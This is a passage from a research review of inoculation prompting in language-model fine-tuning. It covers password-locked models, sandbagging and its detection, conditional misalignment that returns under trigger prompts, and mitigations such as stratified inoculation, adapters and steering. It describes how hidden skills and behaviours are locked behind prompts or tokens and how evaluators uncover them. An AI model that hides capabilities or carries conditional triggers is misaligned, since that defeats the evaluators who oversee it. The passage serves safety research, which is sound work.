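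All the models learned the narrow behaviour about equally well, but those trained with a prompt showed much less of it without the prompt. The drop after training with neutral facts is the best evidence of conditionalization, because a fact about mosquitoes doesn't encourage bad medical advice. In models trained with the evil prompt, the behaviour almost disappeared when the prompt was removed, but some of that drop could be inoculation, since a request for malice probably makes harmful advice more likely.

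Rewording the evil prompt was a poor compromise here because misalignment rose to 16.7%, while the narrow behaviour recovered to only 0.29, less than with neutral facts. This result comes from only one model and one dataset, and the behaviour tested was harmful advice rather than a useful skill. But it confirms that a prompt can keep what the data directly teach, as well as the side effects, from appearing without it.

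### Controls for a sound experiment

An experiment on inoculation needs at least three controls to separate these effects.

The first control is to train with an irrelevant prompt in place of the request, keeping the data and the test the same. If the irrelevant prompt suppresses the undesired trait as much as the request does, the experiment hasn't shown that the request's meaning matters. Several irrelevant prompts are better than one, because their effects differed widely in Riché and Warncke's experiments. They should also be about as long as the request. A commenter on Jose's post suggested this control because a detailed prompt might work just by being long.

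The second control uses many wordings of the request. If the desired trait recovers, the fixed wording was probably holding it back. But rewording reduces indiscriminate conditionalization and may also weaken the inoculation itself, so a rise in the undesired trait doesn't prove that the original protection was fake.

The third is an equal change of prompt in every condition. Researchers often train the ordinary model with a neutral prompt and test it with the same one, while the inoculated model moves from the request to the neutral prompt. Riché and Warncke recommend three unrelated system prompts instead:

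| Model | Training prompt | Test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Neutral prompt A | Neutral prompt C |
| Inoculated | Request B | Neutral prompt C |

Both models then have to generalize to a prompt they weren't trained with. The changes won't be exactly equal, because a request for malice may be further from prompt C than another neutral prompt is. Training with an irrelevant prompt helps estimate how much this difference in distance matters.

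All of these controls need separate scores for the desired and the undesired trait, preferably under several test prompts. In the first experiment, the desired trait was suppressed either partly or completely, depending on whether the test kept a neutral prefix.

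## What remains available behind the prefix

In the August 2026 experiment with harmful medical advice, the model trained with a fixed evil prompt seemed to have learned almost nothing until the researcher restored the prompt. A model may score low without the prefix because it never learned the skill or behaviour, because it learned it but shows it only with the prefix (conditionalization), or because it learned it and then lost it in later training. The table shows what further tests should find in each case.

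| Test | Never learned | Shown only with the prefix | Learned, then erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | Low | Low | Low |
| Training prefix restored | Low | High | Low |
| Training on a few correct examples | Slow gain | Very fast gain | Perhaps slightly faster than if never learned |
| Reading the answer from internal activations | Near chance | High | Near chance |

The simplest test is to restore the prefix. The evidence is again A₁ − B₁, the trained model's lead over the untrained one when both get the same prompt. The last two tests are useful when nobody knows which prefix to restore.

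*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *exhibiting* a capability from *possessing* it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on typical inputs. It possesses the capability if it does the task well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the skill. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating French words could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because the right prompt may be hard to find.

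### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues wanted to know whether developers who test models for dangerous capabilities could uncover one that a model doesn't show. So they hid skills on purpose. For each problem x, they trained a model on two examples:

password + x → strong answer

x → weak answer

In the programming task, a model with seven billion parameters wrote the strong answers and a model with one billion wrote the weak ones. The password was an ordinary sentence. Most of the weak examples contained a different, irrelevant sentence, which taught the trained model not to treat just any added sentence as the password.

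The researchers locked five tasks in this way: writing programs, solving competition maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, answering MMLU questions, and completing a toy task with number functions. They then tried to restore the skills without the password.

On the three realistic tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. One example can't teach a model to program, so the skill must already have been in the weights. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from.

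When the researchers locked both programming and maths in one model, demonstrations from one subject also restored performance in the other. This worked even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations limited how much performance the training recovered. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below what they could do with the password. A developer who has only mediocre examples could therefore underestimate what a model has learned.

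Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing any, was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining mistakes if the locked model sometimes succeeded without the password. In maths, the locked model imitated a small model that almost never solved the problems, so there were few correct answers to reward. When the researchers trained the model to write random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning failed because there were no correct answers to reward. Hints solve the same problem for models that fail every attempt at a hard task.

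Password-locking differs from ordinary training with a prefix because half of the examples train the model to do badly without the password. Ordinary prefixed training has no such examples, so skills learned that way may be easier to restore. But Greenblatt and colleagues mostly locked pretrained models by brief fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. To check this, they trained small models on the toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, though still only a small number. A skill might likewise depend more on a prefix that is present throughout pretraining than on one added in fine-tuning.

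Later experiments also showed that locked skills are easy to recover. Taylor, Black and colleagues found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025) that training on one correct demonstration of a test restored full performance in all their password-locked models, which they had built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. But some models with no hidden skills also improved. One example can, for instance, teach a model the expected format, so a quick gain does not prove that a skill was hidden unless an unlocked model gains much less.

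*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) goes further by restoring skills without changing the weights. The method uses about 40 pairs of runs to compare a model's activations when it shows a skill and when it hides it, then adjusts the activations during ordinary use. For password-locked models, the runs that show the skill include the password, so the method can't uncover a skill whose prefix is unknown. Its success is still good evidence that the skill was already in the model, because adjusting activations doesn't train the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the most widely used approach.

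### Evidence that knowledge is gone

Comparing how fast a model relearns something with how fast it learns something new can help show whether later training erased it. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made this comparison using invented facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One copy of the model learned the facts, while a control copy was trained on the same names and possible answers but never shown how they were paired. Both copies then trained on about 3,000 other facts, until the first had forgotten most of what set it apart from the control.

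The copy that had once known the facts relearned them faster than the control, and needed about 18% fewer updates than it took to learn new facts. The forgetting was only partial, so the result doesn't show that a fully erased fact leaves a trace. It does suggest, roughly, that a faded fact has to be mostly learned again, whereas a locked skill can come back after one example. The tasks and models are too different to compare the numbers directly.

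Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, instead looks for the answer inside the model. For each of a set of multiple-choice questions that the model can answer, the method takes the activation at the end of the correct option and subtracts the average activation at the end of the wrong ones. Averaging these differences across questions gives a direction in the model's activations. On a new question, the option whose activation lies furthest along that direction is the one the model recognises as correct, even if it gives a different answer.

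On questions the models didn't know, this method picked the right option 28–40% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. It was right 85–93% of the time for most of the models trained to hide their answers, including a password-locked one, but 63% of the time for a model trained to imitate a weaker one. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, its accuracy dropped to the level for unknown questions.

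The test can distinguish hidden knowledge from knowledge that prompts can no longer reach, but it can't show that the weights have lost every trace of that knowledge. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring back some unlearned knowledge, and that a model trained to evade the test could defeat it. The test also checks only whether a model recognises an answer, and a model that can do that may still be unable to write a program.

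Studies of unlearning show that whether a model recovers lost knowledge depends heavily on the test, so a model that fails to recover it after one kind of retraining may still recover it after another. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which is about reversing unlearning by retraining, reports that several kinds of prompt failed to restore the lost knowledge in one model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored nearly all of it after about 24 steps, while retraining on text that resembled the test questions restored much less.

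### Inoculated models that misbehave again

An inoculated model shows the unwanted behaviour only with the training prompt, just as a password-locked model shows its skill only with the password. Without the prefix, the behaviour and the skill are hidden, but the models still have them.

A developer who wants to recover a useful skill only has to find one prompt, or a few examples, that bring it back. Ruling out a harmful behaviour is harder, because it must not appear under any prompt that users might write, and no list of tests can establish that.

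In an appendix to *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under the prompt about a malicious assistant. The models behaved well with no system prompt or with one that asked for honesty and harmlessness, but gave misaligned answers again when a prompt described them as malicious or evil. Prompts about writing code, even secure code, also led to some misaligned answers. Tan and colleagues therefore distinguish inoculation from unlearning.

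Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues from training. They trained eight more GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the same inoculation prompt. Harmless instructions to be truthful or direct brought back misaligned answers. The original model and models trained on secure code did not misbehave under these instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain the result.

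Another dataset leads GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler when questions ask for answers in a particular format. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name. After inoculation with a prompt about playing unexpected characters, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time without the prompt. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100%, much higher than the 31% without inoculation.

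Instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back in many runs, possibly because a prompt that forbids a behaviour has the same topic and many of the same words as one that requests it. The results varied a lot. Under one related prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, only close variations of that prompt had any effect.

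### Mixing in good examples

Harmful examples in real training data are usually mixed with many harmless ones. Dubiński and colleagues therefore mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, without any inoculation prompt. They then asked general questions, either with no system prompt or with one that required answers in a code-like format.

| Model | No system prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
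|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The percentages are the share of answers that were misaligned. The GPT-4o models would pass ordinary tests almost regardless of how much insecure code they had trained on. But even a mixture with 5% insecure code left some misalignment under the code format. The misbehaviour extended beyond code to the same broad range of harmful answers as in models trained on insecure code alone.

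The condition can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on data that was 20% harmful fish recipes and 80% normal recipes for other dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but gave them 1.4–8.7% of the time on three questions reworded to mention the sea or seafood.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned under the code format, about ten times the rate without the format. Dubiński and colleagues correctly present this as evidence that the problem survives, but the remaining effect is very small next to the 22.3% in the table. Other cues might still produce a larger effect.

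Clean examples can strengthen a hidden behaviour if they lack the prefix that the harmful ones have. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) replaced four fifths of a set of inoculated reward-hacking examples with clean answers under an ordinary prompt. Misalignment rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but did not change under the ordinary one, probably because the contrast taught the model to link the behaviour to the inoculation prompt.

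### Training on the model's own answers

Inoculation seems to leave less misalignment behind the prompt when the model wrote the training answers itself. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set of answers separately, with that request as the inoculation prompt. When tested with the same request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. The version trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers when the request was replaced with a harmless variation or one with the opposite meaning.

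The small-loss principle predicts this direction. Answers that a model writes under a prompt are already likely under that prompt, so training on them leaves less to learn. In tests with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, Dubiński and colleagues found that conditional misalignment increased with the loss on the training answers. But the benefit is not dependable, because training a model on its own answers substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but did not help Qwen3-32B.

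Adding written reasoning to the training answers may also help. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Qwen's answers, 18.4% of its own answers were misaligned under the inoculation prompt. The rate was 3.1% when Qwen reasoned before answering and the training data included that reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works like a longer inoculation prompt, because it explains why the answer is deliberately wrong. But the rate was 6.3% when they kept those same answers and deleted the reasoning, so most of the improvement came from some other difference in the training data, such as the answers themselves or the empty reasoning tags.

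These experiments make it more plausible that inoculation leaves less conditional misalignment in reinforcement learning, where models write their own answers and usually reason first. They don't test this, because they used supervised training.

### What the prompt does to an untrained model

A high rate of misbehaviour under the training prompt can be misleading, because the prompt might cause misbehaviour in any model. The August 2026 experiment on medical advice included a control for this.

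Training with a prompt had reduced misaligned answers in ordinary use without damaging the models. On MMLU, the model trained with the evil prompt scored 75.4%, the one trained with neutral facts 75.8%, and the one trained with thousands of rewordings 75.6%, all about the same as the untrained model's 75.2%. Only the model trained with no prompt did worse, at 69.4%.

The researcher then restored the training prompts on a smaller set of eight questions.

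| Training prompt | Misaligned with no prompt | Misaligned with training prompt | Untrained model with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil prompt | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Neutral facts | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

The evil prompt draws many misaligned answers from the trained model, but it draws about as many from a model that never saw the harmful data. The difference, A₁ − B₁, is −2.9 points, so these answers give no evidence that broad misalignment remained. For neutral facts, the difference is 22.4 points. Here the training must have created the trigger, since a harmless fact almost never makes a model without that training misbehave.

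Internal measurements suggest that the evil prompt also hid some misalignment. The researcher measured how far each model's activations lay along a direction associated with misalignment, after subtracting the prompt's effect on a comparison model. On this scale, 0 is the openly misaligned model and 1 is a model trained on correct medical advice. All three models scored above 1.3 without a prompt and between 0.50 and 0.53 with their training prompts, about halfway between the two reference models. This direction also reflects ordinary training on medical questions, so it is an imperfect measure of misalignment.

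The model trained with neutral facts also gave misaligned answers when prompted with facts it had never seen. It did so 17–25% of the time with five new facts, as often as with the training prompts, but almost never with an instruction about writing style. Greenblatt and colleagues had used irrelevant sentences as decoys to prevent this kind of spread, but nothing in this model's training data taught it to tell one fact from another.

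This is a practical argument against using irrelevant prompts as a safeguard. Real system prompts often state facts, such as the date, so a user could set off the behaviour by accident. The model trained with the evil prompt stayed at or below 0.3% on the two new facts the researcher tried. Dubiński and colleagues' results with the same prompt are less reassuring, because harmless instructions did bring misalignment back, but they used a different model and different data.

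### Predicting which prompts bring a behaviour back

If opposite instructions and unrelated facts can both act as triggers, a developer can't find the dangerous prompts just by searching for wording similar to the training prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tested whether looking at the model's internal state is a better way to find them.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, putting the evil prompt before every example. They tested the models with 18 system prompts, including direct requests for bad advice, professional roles and harmless instructions. For the smaller model, misaligned answers averaged 1.2% with an empty prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt.

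For each prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and computed their cosine similarity to the average activations over the training examples. They also measured how similar the prompt's wording was to the training prompt's, using a separate model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and how much of the behaviour each prompt brought back, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

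| Behaviour | Model size | Similar internal state | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

In the capital-letters test, the training prompt asked for capitals, and the answers were in capitals and a foreign language. Similarity in wording to the training prompt was no help in this test. One reason may be that the test included instructions not to use capitals, which are worded like the training prompt but ask for the opposite. Other prompts, such as requests for a public proclamation, never mention capitals but suggest a style that often uses them.

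Some of the prompts in the misalignment test would draw bad advice even from an untrained model, so part of that correlation may reflect the model simply following instructions. The results are also only correlations. To show that the internal state causes the behaviour to return, researchers would have to change that state while keeping the prompt the same. As a screening tool, the measure needs no generated answers, but it requires the inoculated training examples, which an outside tester usually won't have.

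## Ways to keep the skill and contain the behaviour

Screening prompts after training can uncover hidden misbehaviour, but it can't restore a useful skill that a fixed prompt has held back. Several groups have therefore changed the training so that only the desired trait carries over to ordinary use.

### Two scores for one model

To compare these methods, researchers need two scores, both measured without the training prefix. Let D and U be the trained model's levels of the desired and undesired traits, and D₀ and U₀ the untrained model's. *Clean* data show only the desired trait, and *mixed* data show both. Then

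retention = (D − D₀) / (D_clean − D₀)

leakage = (U − U₀) / (U_mixed − U₀)

D_clean is the level after ordinary training on clean data, and U_mixed is the level after ordinary training on mixed data. Suppression is 1 minus leakage, and an ideal method scores 1 on both retention and suppression.

A model that learns nothing has D = D₀ and U = U₀, so it has perfect suppression and no retention. It would beat every useful method if suppression were the only measure. Ordinary training on mixed data gives the opposite result, a retention of about 1 and a suppression of 0. *Inoculation Adapters* chooses between versions of a method by subtracting leakage from retention, which gives both extremes a score of about 0.

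A method is on the *frontier* if no other method improves one score without worsening the other. This is a weak requirement, since a method that blocks all learning can be at one end of the frontier.

### Stratified inoculation prompting

With plain inoculation, every training example starts with the request, so the model never practises the desired trait without it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues fill this gap with a small number of clean examples. Their method, *stratified inoculation prompting*, works as follows for a dataset of 5,000 examples:

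1. Find 250 examples (5%) that almost certainly lack the undesired trait.
2. Repeat each one five times, so that they fill 1,250 of the 5,000 training places, and fill the rest with 3,750 different mixed examples.
3. Put the inoculation prompt in front of every mixed example.
4. Put varied ordinary prompts in front of the clean examples.
5. Remove all of these prompts when the model is in use.

The ordinary prompts are split equally among four kinds: a description of a general assistant or no prompt at all, an unrelated fact, a request for the opposite of the undesired trait, and a quotation of the inoculation prompt with an instruction not to follow it.

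In one of the six experiments, the desired trait was adding historical background to answers about extreme sports, and the undesired trait was giving dangerous advice. A mixed answer about free diving mentions the sport's history and then tells a nervous beginner to dive deeper each time without worrying about safety. The clean version gives the same history but recommends gradual progress and safety protocols.

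The table gives scores from 0 to 100, averaged over three training runs. The first number in each cell is for the desired trait and the second is for the undesired one. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were tested with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

| Desired / undesired trait | Plain inoculation | Stratified | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / flattering agreement | 94 / 47 | 95 / 23 | 100 / 21 |
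| French / capitals | 53 / 12 | 71 / 5 | 67 / 5 |
| Stating confidence / poetic style | 68 / 16 | 81 / 11 | 85 / 20 |
| Historical background / dangerous sports advice | 77 / 58 | 83 / 23 | 82 / 27 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 88 / 77 | 80 / 17 | 83 / 5 |
| Conditional advice / dangerous medical advice | 83 / 73 | 90 / 23 | 87 / 18 |

Plain inoculation used each of the same 250 clean examples once, with the inoculation prompt in front. The last column comes from 5,000 different clean examples.

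The stratified method suppressed the undesired trait better than plain inoculation in all six experiments and kept more of the desired trait in five. The exception was technical language in financial advice, where plain inoculation scored higher, possibly because the harmful answers in the data used more jargon than the clean ones. Training on the harmful answers alone raised the score to 90, which supports this explanation. Overall, the stratified method retained 97% of the desired trait.

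The stratified method compared less well with clean data when the prompts were more varied. Across six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for the undesired trait, the average score for that trait was 53 with plain inoculation, 22 with the stratified method and 16 with clean data. In the three experiments with harmful advice, the highest scores came from prompts structured like the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice."

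Dymkiewicz and colleagues also measured emergent misalignment, using general questions unrelated to the training advice. The table gives the share of coherent answers that were harmful.

| Harmful advice in training | Ordinary training | Plain inoculation | Stratified | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 76.0% | 28.5% | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Extreme sports | 33.9% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
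| Medical | 59.9% | 29.3% | 10.6% | 11.7% |

The stratified method was clearly better than plain inoculation, but its small lead over clean data could be due to chance. The financial results are also hard to interpret because only about a fifth of the answers from the models trained on clean data were coherent enough to count.

The desired traits in these experiments are habits that the models could mostly show already if asked. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a habit carries over than of whether a new ability does.

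### What the clean examples contribute

The method changes both the prompts in front of the clean examples and how often those examples appear. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tested each change on its own. The table shows scores averaged over the six experiments.

| Prompt in front of clean examples | Share of training | Desired trait | Undesired trait, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt | 5% | 77 | 53 |
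| "You are a helpful assistant." | 5% | 82 | 43 |
| Varied ordinary prompts | 5% | 81 | 35 |
| Varied ordinary prompts | 25% | 83 | 22 |

Most of the improvement in the desired trait came from using any ordinary prompt. Varying the prompt and repeating the examples mainly suppressed the undesired trait. Repetition also helped when the clean examples kept the inoculation prompt, but that version did worse on both scores than the full method.

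Repeating just 50 clean examples until they filled half of the training places lowered leakage by 25 percentage points compared with using each one once. But with the usual 250 examples, repeating them to fill half of the places instead of a quarter raised leakage by about two points.

The clean examples must also show the desired trait. In one version of the French experiment, nine tenths of the training answers were in capitalised French with the inoculation prompt in front. When the remaining tenth were ordinary English answers, the model scored 2 out of 100 for French in ordinary use, the same as before training. When they were in ordinary French, it scored 61 to 69. French answers to school maths problems worked nearly as well as French answers to requests like those in the rest of the data.

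Training on thousands of French answers with the prompt had no visible effect without it, presumably because the English examples taught the model to use French only with the prompt. This is a reason to avoid adding generic harmless data to an inoculated dataset.

Treating an example with the undesired trait as clean does much more harm than inoculating a clean one. When 5% of the supposedly clean answers showed the trait, its average score rose from 22 to 30, even though these were only 12 or 13 different examples filling 60 of the 5,000 training places. The score rose to 44 at 25%, and to 59 at 50%, which is worse than plain inoculation. But when half of the inoculated answers were clean, the score barely changed, at 20. It is therefore safer to inoculate any doubtful example. The mistakes in this test were random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss the subtlest cases, and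 nobody has tested that here.

### Making the behaviour harder to request

The stratified method leaves the undesired trait available to anyone who types the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested two extensions that restrict this.

*Backdoor dilution* replaces some of the mixed answers behind the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The trait under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share of mixed answers left, so replacing half of them about halved it, while retention stayed at 97–98%. Clarke and colleagues had also added clean answers, but under an ordinary prompt, which strengthened the link between the inoculation prompt and the behaviour. However, replacing half of the answers takes 1,875 more clean ones, while the stratified method is meant for developers who have only a few.

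*Password-locked inoculation* adds a condition to the inoculation prompt, such as "only when dziew is present". Mixed examples always have the right password, while some clean examples have a wrong one or none. In the three harmful-advice experiments, the inoculation prompt with the right password led to misaligned answers 50–77% of the time. The highest rate among 13 alternatives, including wrong, altered and missing passwords, was 4–16%. The developer would then delete the password from users' messages.

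This lock looks weaker in a later test by Africa and Holmes on other models. With altered or wrong passwords, the models' sports and financial advice scored 0.14 to 0.55 higher for danger than the untrained models' advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. A filter that corrected unusual spellings and blocked the password did not solve the problem.

Africa and Holmes instead use a label that users can't type. They add a new token to the vocabulary and train only that token, on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the undesired trait. The token then serves as the whole inoculation prompt, alongside clean examples under ordinary prompts. They delete it before release. After training on dangerous sports advice, typing the English inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers 12–32% of the time with the stratified method and at most 6% with the token. But the behaviour is still in the weights.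 It returned when they put the token back, and in two of the three models it also returned in response to ordinary text found by an automated search using the model's gradients.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trains a similar token earlier, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, with mixed results. German and Shakespearean answers carried over to ordinary use about as well as with inoculation prompting, but answers in capitals or as poetry carried over less. Inoculation prompting was the better method overall.

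### Inoculation adapters

A removable set of weights can also replace the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* first uses examples that show only the undesired trait to train a LoRA add-on. It freezes this add-on, attaches it to the model, and uses the mixed data to train a second one. It then discards the first add-on and keeps the second.

The reasoning is the same as for a prompt. The model already shows the undesired trait with the first add-on in place, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. In most of the experiments, the loss at the start of training was indeed lower with the frozen add-on attached.

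The method has three variants. Let h be the activations entering a layer, and A and B the add-on's two thin matrices. The frozen add-on contributes

B (g ⊙ A h)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and g is a list of numbers that control its strength.

- In the *plain* adapter, every entry of g is 1, so the frozen add-on is always fully on.
- In the *gated* adapter, g = σ(W h + b), which lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b, so the model can turn the frozen add-on down where it doesn't help.
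- The *complementary-gated* adapter also multiplies the corresponding part of the second add-on by 1 − g. Where the frozen add-on is strong, the second one contributes little and learns little.

The researchers compared the variants with other methods in nine experiments, using models from five families. The undesired traits included flattery, hate speech, poetic style and three kinds of emergent misalignment. They also looked for triggers in three of the experiments, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords.

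| Variant | Desired trait kept | Undesired trait suppressed | Unexpected triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Less than with inoculation prompting | Most | None found |
| Gated | About as much as with preventative steering | More than with preventative steering | A few weak ones |
| Complementary-gated | About as much as with ordinary training | About as much as with preventative steering | Several, but weaker than with inoculation prompting |

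On average, the three variants formed a better frontier than the other methods. But the confidence intervals are wide because results varied a lot between experiments, and the researchers don't claim to know how large the advantage is. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the adapters, since inoculation prompting and preventative steering could use the best of three prompts in each of the four misalignment experiments.

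Control experiments show that the content of the frozen add-on matters. A random add-on of the same size gave the same results as ordinary training. An add-on trained on an unrelated trait reduced both traits somewhat, which suggests that weights, like an irrelevant sentence, can act as a fixed prefix.

Removing the adapter also doesn't prevent deliberate misuse. Prompts that directly asked for the undesired trait could still produce it, perhaps because fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals.

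### French in cipher

A prompt can't inoculate a model against a behaviour it can't perform, because asking for the behaviour doesn't make it more likely. The researchers tested this with a cipher that Llama 3.1-70B could not write even with full instructions.

Number the letters of each word from 0. The cipher moves letter i forward in the alphabet by

(7 + i) mod 21

places. In the French word "chat", c moves 7 places to j, h moves 8 to p, a moves 9 to j, and t moves 10 to d, which gives "jpjd". The model trained on 50,000 answers that were in French but written in this cipher, so it never saw a readable French word in the training answers. The desired trait was answering in French, enciphered or not, and the undesired capability was writing coherent answers in the cipher.

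Ordinary training slowly taught the cipher. The quality of the deciphered French, on a scale from 0 to 1, was near 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. Inoculation prompting did not prevent this. For the adapters, the researchers first trained an add-on using about 48,000 enciphered answers from another source. With that add-on frozen and later removed, all three variants learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

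Every training answer combined French with a cipher, and the experiment separates the two. The frozen add-on supplied the cipher, so the model only had to learn to choose French, and it carried that choice over to readable text. But Llama could already speak French, so only the cipher was a new ability. The result shows that a method can leave out a new ability, but not that a new ability would survive the removal of the adapter. There was also little cipher to leave out, since even the ordinary model wrote it poorly.

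Adapters also suppressed hate speech, which Qwen2.5-7B refused to produce on request, and partly suppressed flattery in a model with no instruction training. Preventative steering worked in two of these three hard cases, probably the cipher and the hate speech, since only the adapters had any effect on flattery.

### Steering, ablation and staying close to the original model

*Inoculation Adapters* compares three other methods on the same two axes. All of them act only during training.

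*Preventative steering* adds a fixed vector for the undesired trait to the model's activations. Grant and colleagues tested it with an "evil" direction. It was among the better methods before the adapters, and it retained more of the skill than the plain adapter but suppressed the behaviour less. To find the vector, Grant and colleagues had the model answer questions under an evil prompt and a neutral one, and kept only the pairs in which a judge could tell the two answers apart.

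Steering does not always suppress a behaviour fully, and it can change other behaviour unintentionally. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered three models while training them on flattering or made-up answers. Scores on MMLU stayed almost level. At the strongest setting, flattery was still at 28–76% and made-up answers at 70–95%, compared with 89–100% without steering. Steering against made-up answers also changed how often harmful requests succeeded, from 72% to 4% in one model. The training data had weakened refusals, and much of this change may simply have reversed that. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and did not measure a desired trait.

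*Concept ablation* does the opposite of steering. It removes the directions that represent the undesired trait from the activations during training:

h ← h − Q Qᵀ h

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, which the model then can't use to fit the data. On average, this method did worse than the adapters' frontier.

*KL regularization* adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model on neutral text:

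loss = task loss + λ KL( p_trained ‖ p_original )

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty performed worst overall, even with the best of three values of λ in each experiment. It doesn't distinguish between the traits, so it also discourages the desired trait from spreading to neutral text.

### The methods side by side

Africa and Holmes compared several methods on one task, again with historical background as the desired trait and dangerous sports advice as the undesired one. They ran each method three times on each of three models. In this table, retention is the percentage of answers with historical background, and danger is scored from 0 to 1.

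| Method | Background: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | Danger: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Plain inoculation | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Reworded inoculation | 71.7% | 23.2% | 45.2% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Inoculation adapter | 2.5% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Stratified inoculation | 96.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
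| Removable token | 98.5% | 89.2% | 48.8% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gradient routing | 89.2% | 12.7% | 75.7% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

*Gradient routing* sends the updates from harmful examples into a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. Those examples also contained the historical background, which is probably why Gemma lost so much of it.

The inoculation adapter almost eliminated the desired trait, a far worse result than in the paper that introduced it. Africa and Holmes seem to have tested only the plain version of the adapter, which was already the weakest at retention. Plain inoculation also retained far less here than in the similar experiment by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, where it scored 77 for historical background. The models and scoring differed, and the learning rate was ten times lower, so either method's retention may depend heavily on such details.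 The methods that mixed in clean examples under ordinary prompts retained more, although the removable token kept only 15–27% of the background in OLMo's medical and financial answers.

### When to filter instead

If a developer has enough clean data, training on that data alone is simpler and usually safer. In the financial experiment by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, the undesired trait scored 4 across varied prompts after training on clean data and 29 after training with the stratified method. Khalifa and colleagues also got better results by removing the cheating examples than by inoculating against them.

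Filtering can work even when few examples remain. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models on only the 250 clean examples, repeated about 20 times to match the usual amount of training. Retention was 91%, compared with 97% for the stratified method, and leakage was 5% rather than 12%. In four of the six experiments, the desired trait scored above the stratified method's result or within about three points of it. In those four, the mixed examples added little benefit and increased the risk of leakage.

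The mixed data helped in the other two experiments. For historical background, repeating the clean examples scored 66, compared with 83 for the stratified method. In the financial experiment it scored 73, compared with 80, and nearly half of the answers were too garbled to score. Keeping the mixed examples makes most sense when the desired trait needs more practice than the clean examples can provide, which is more likely for a difficult skill than for a habit of style.

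The methods also differ in what the developer has to supply besides the training data:

| Method | Extra data and labels |
|---|---|
| Filtering | A reliable label for each example kept, and enough clean examples |
| Plain inoculation | A prompt that brings out the undesired trait |
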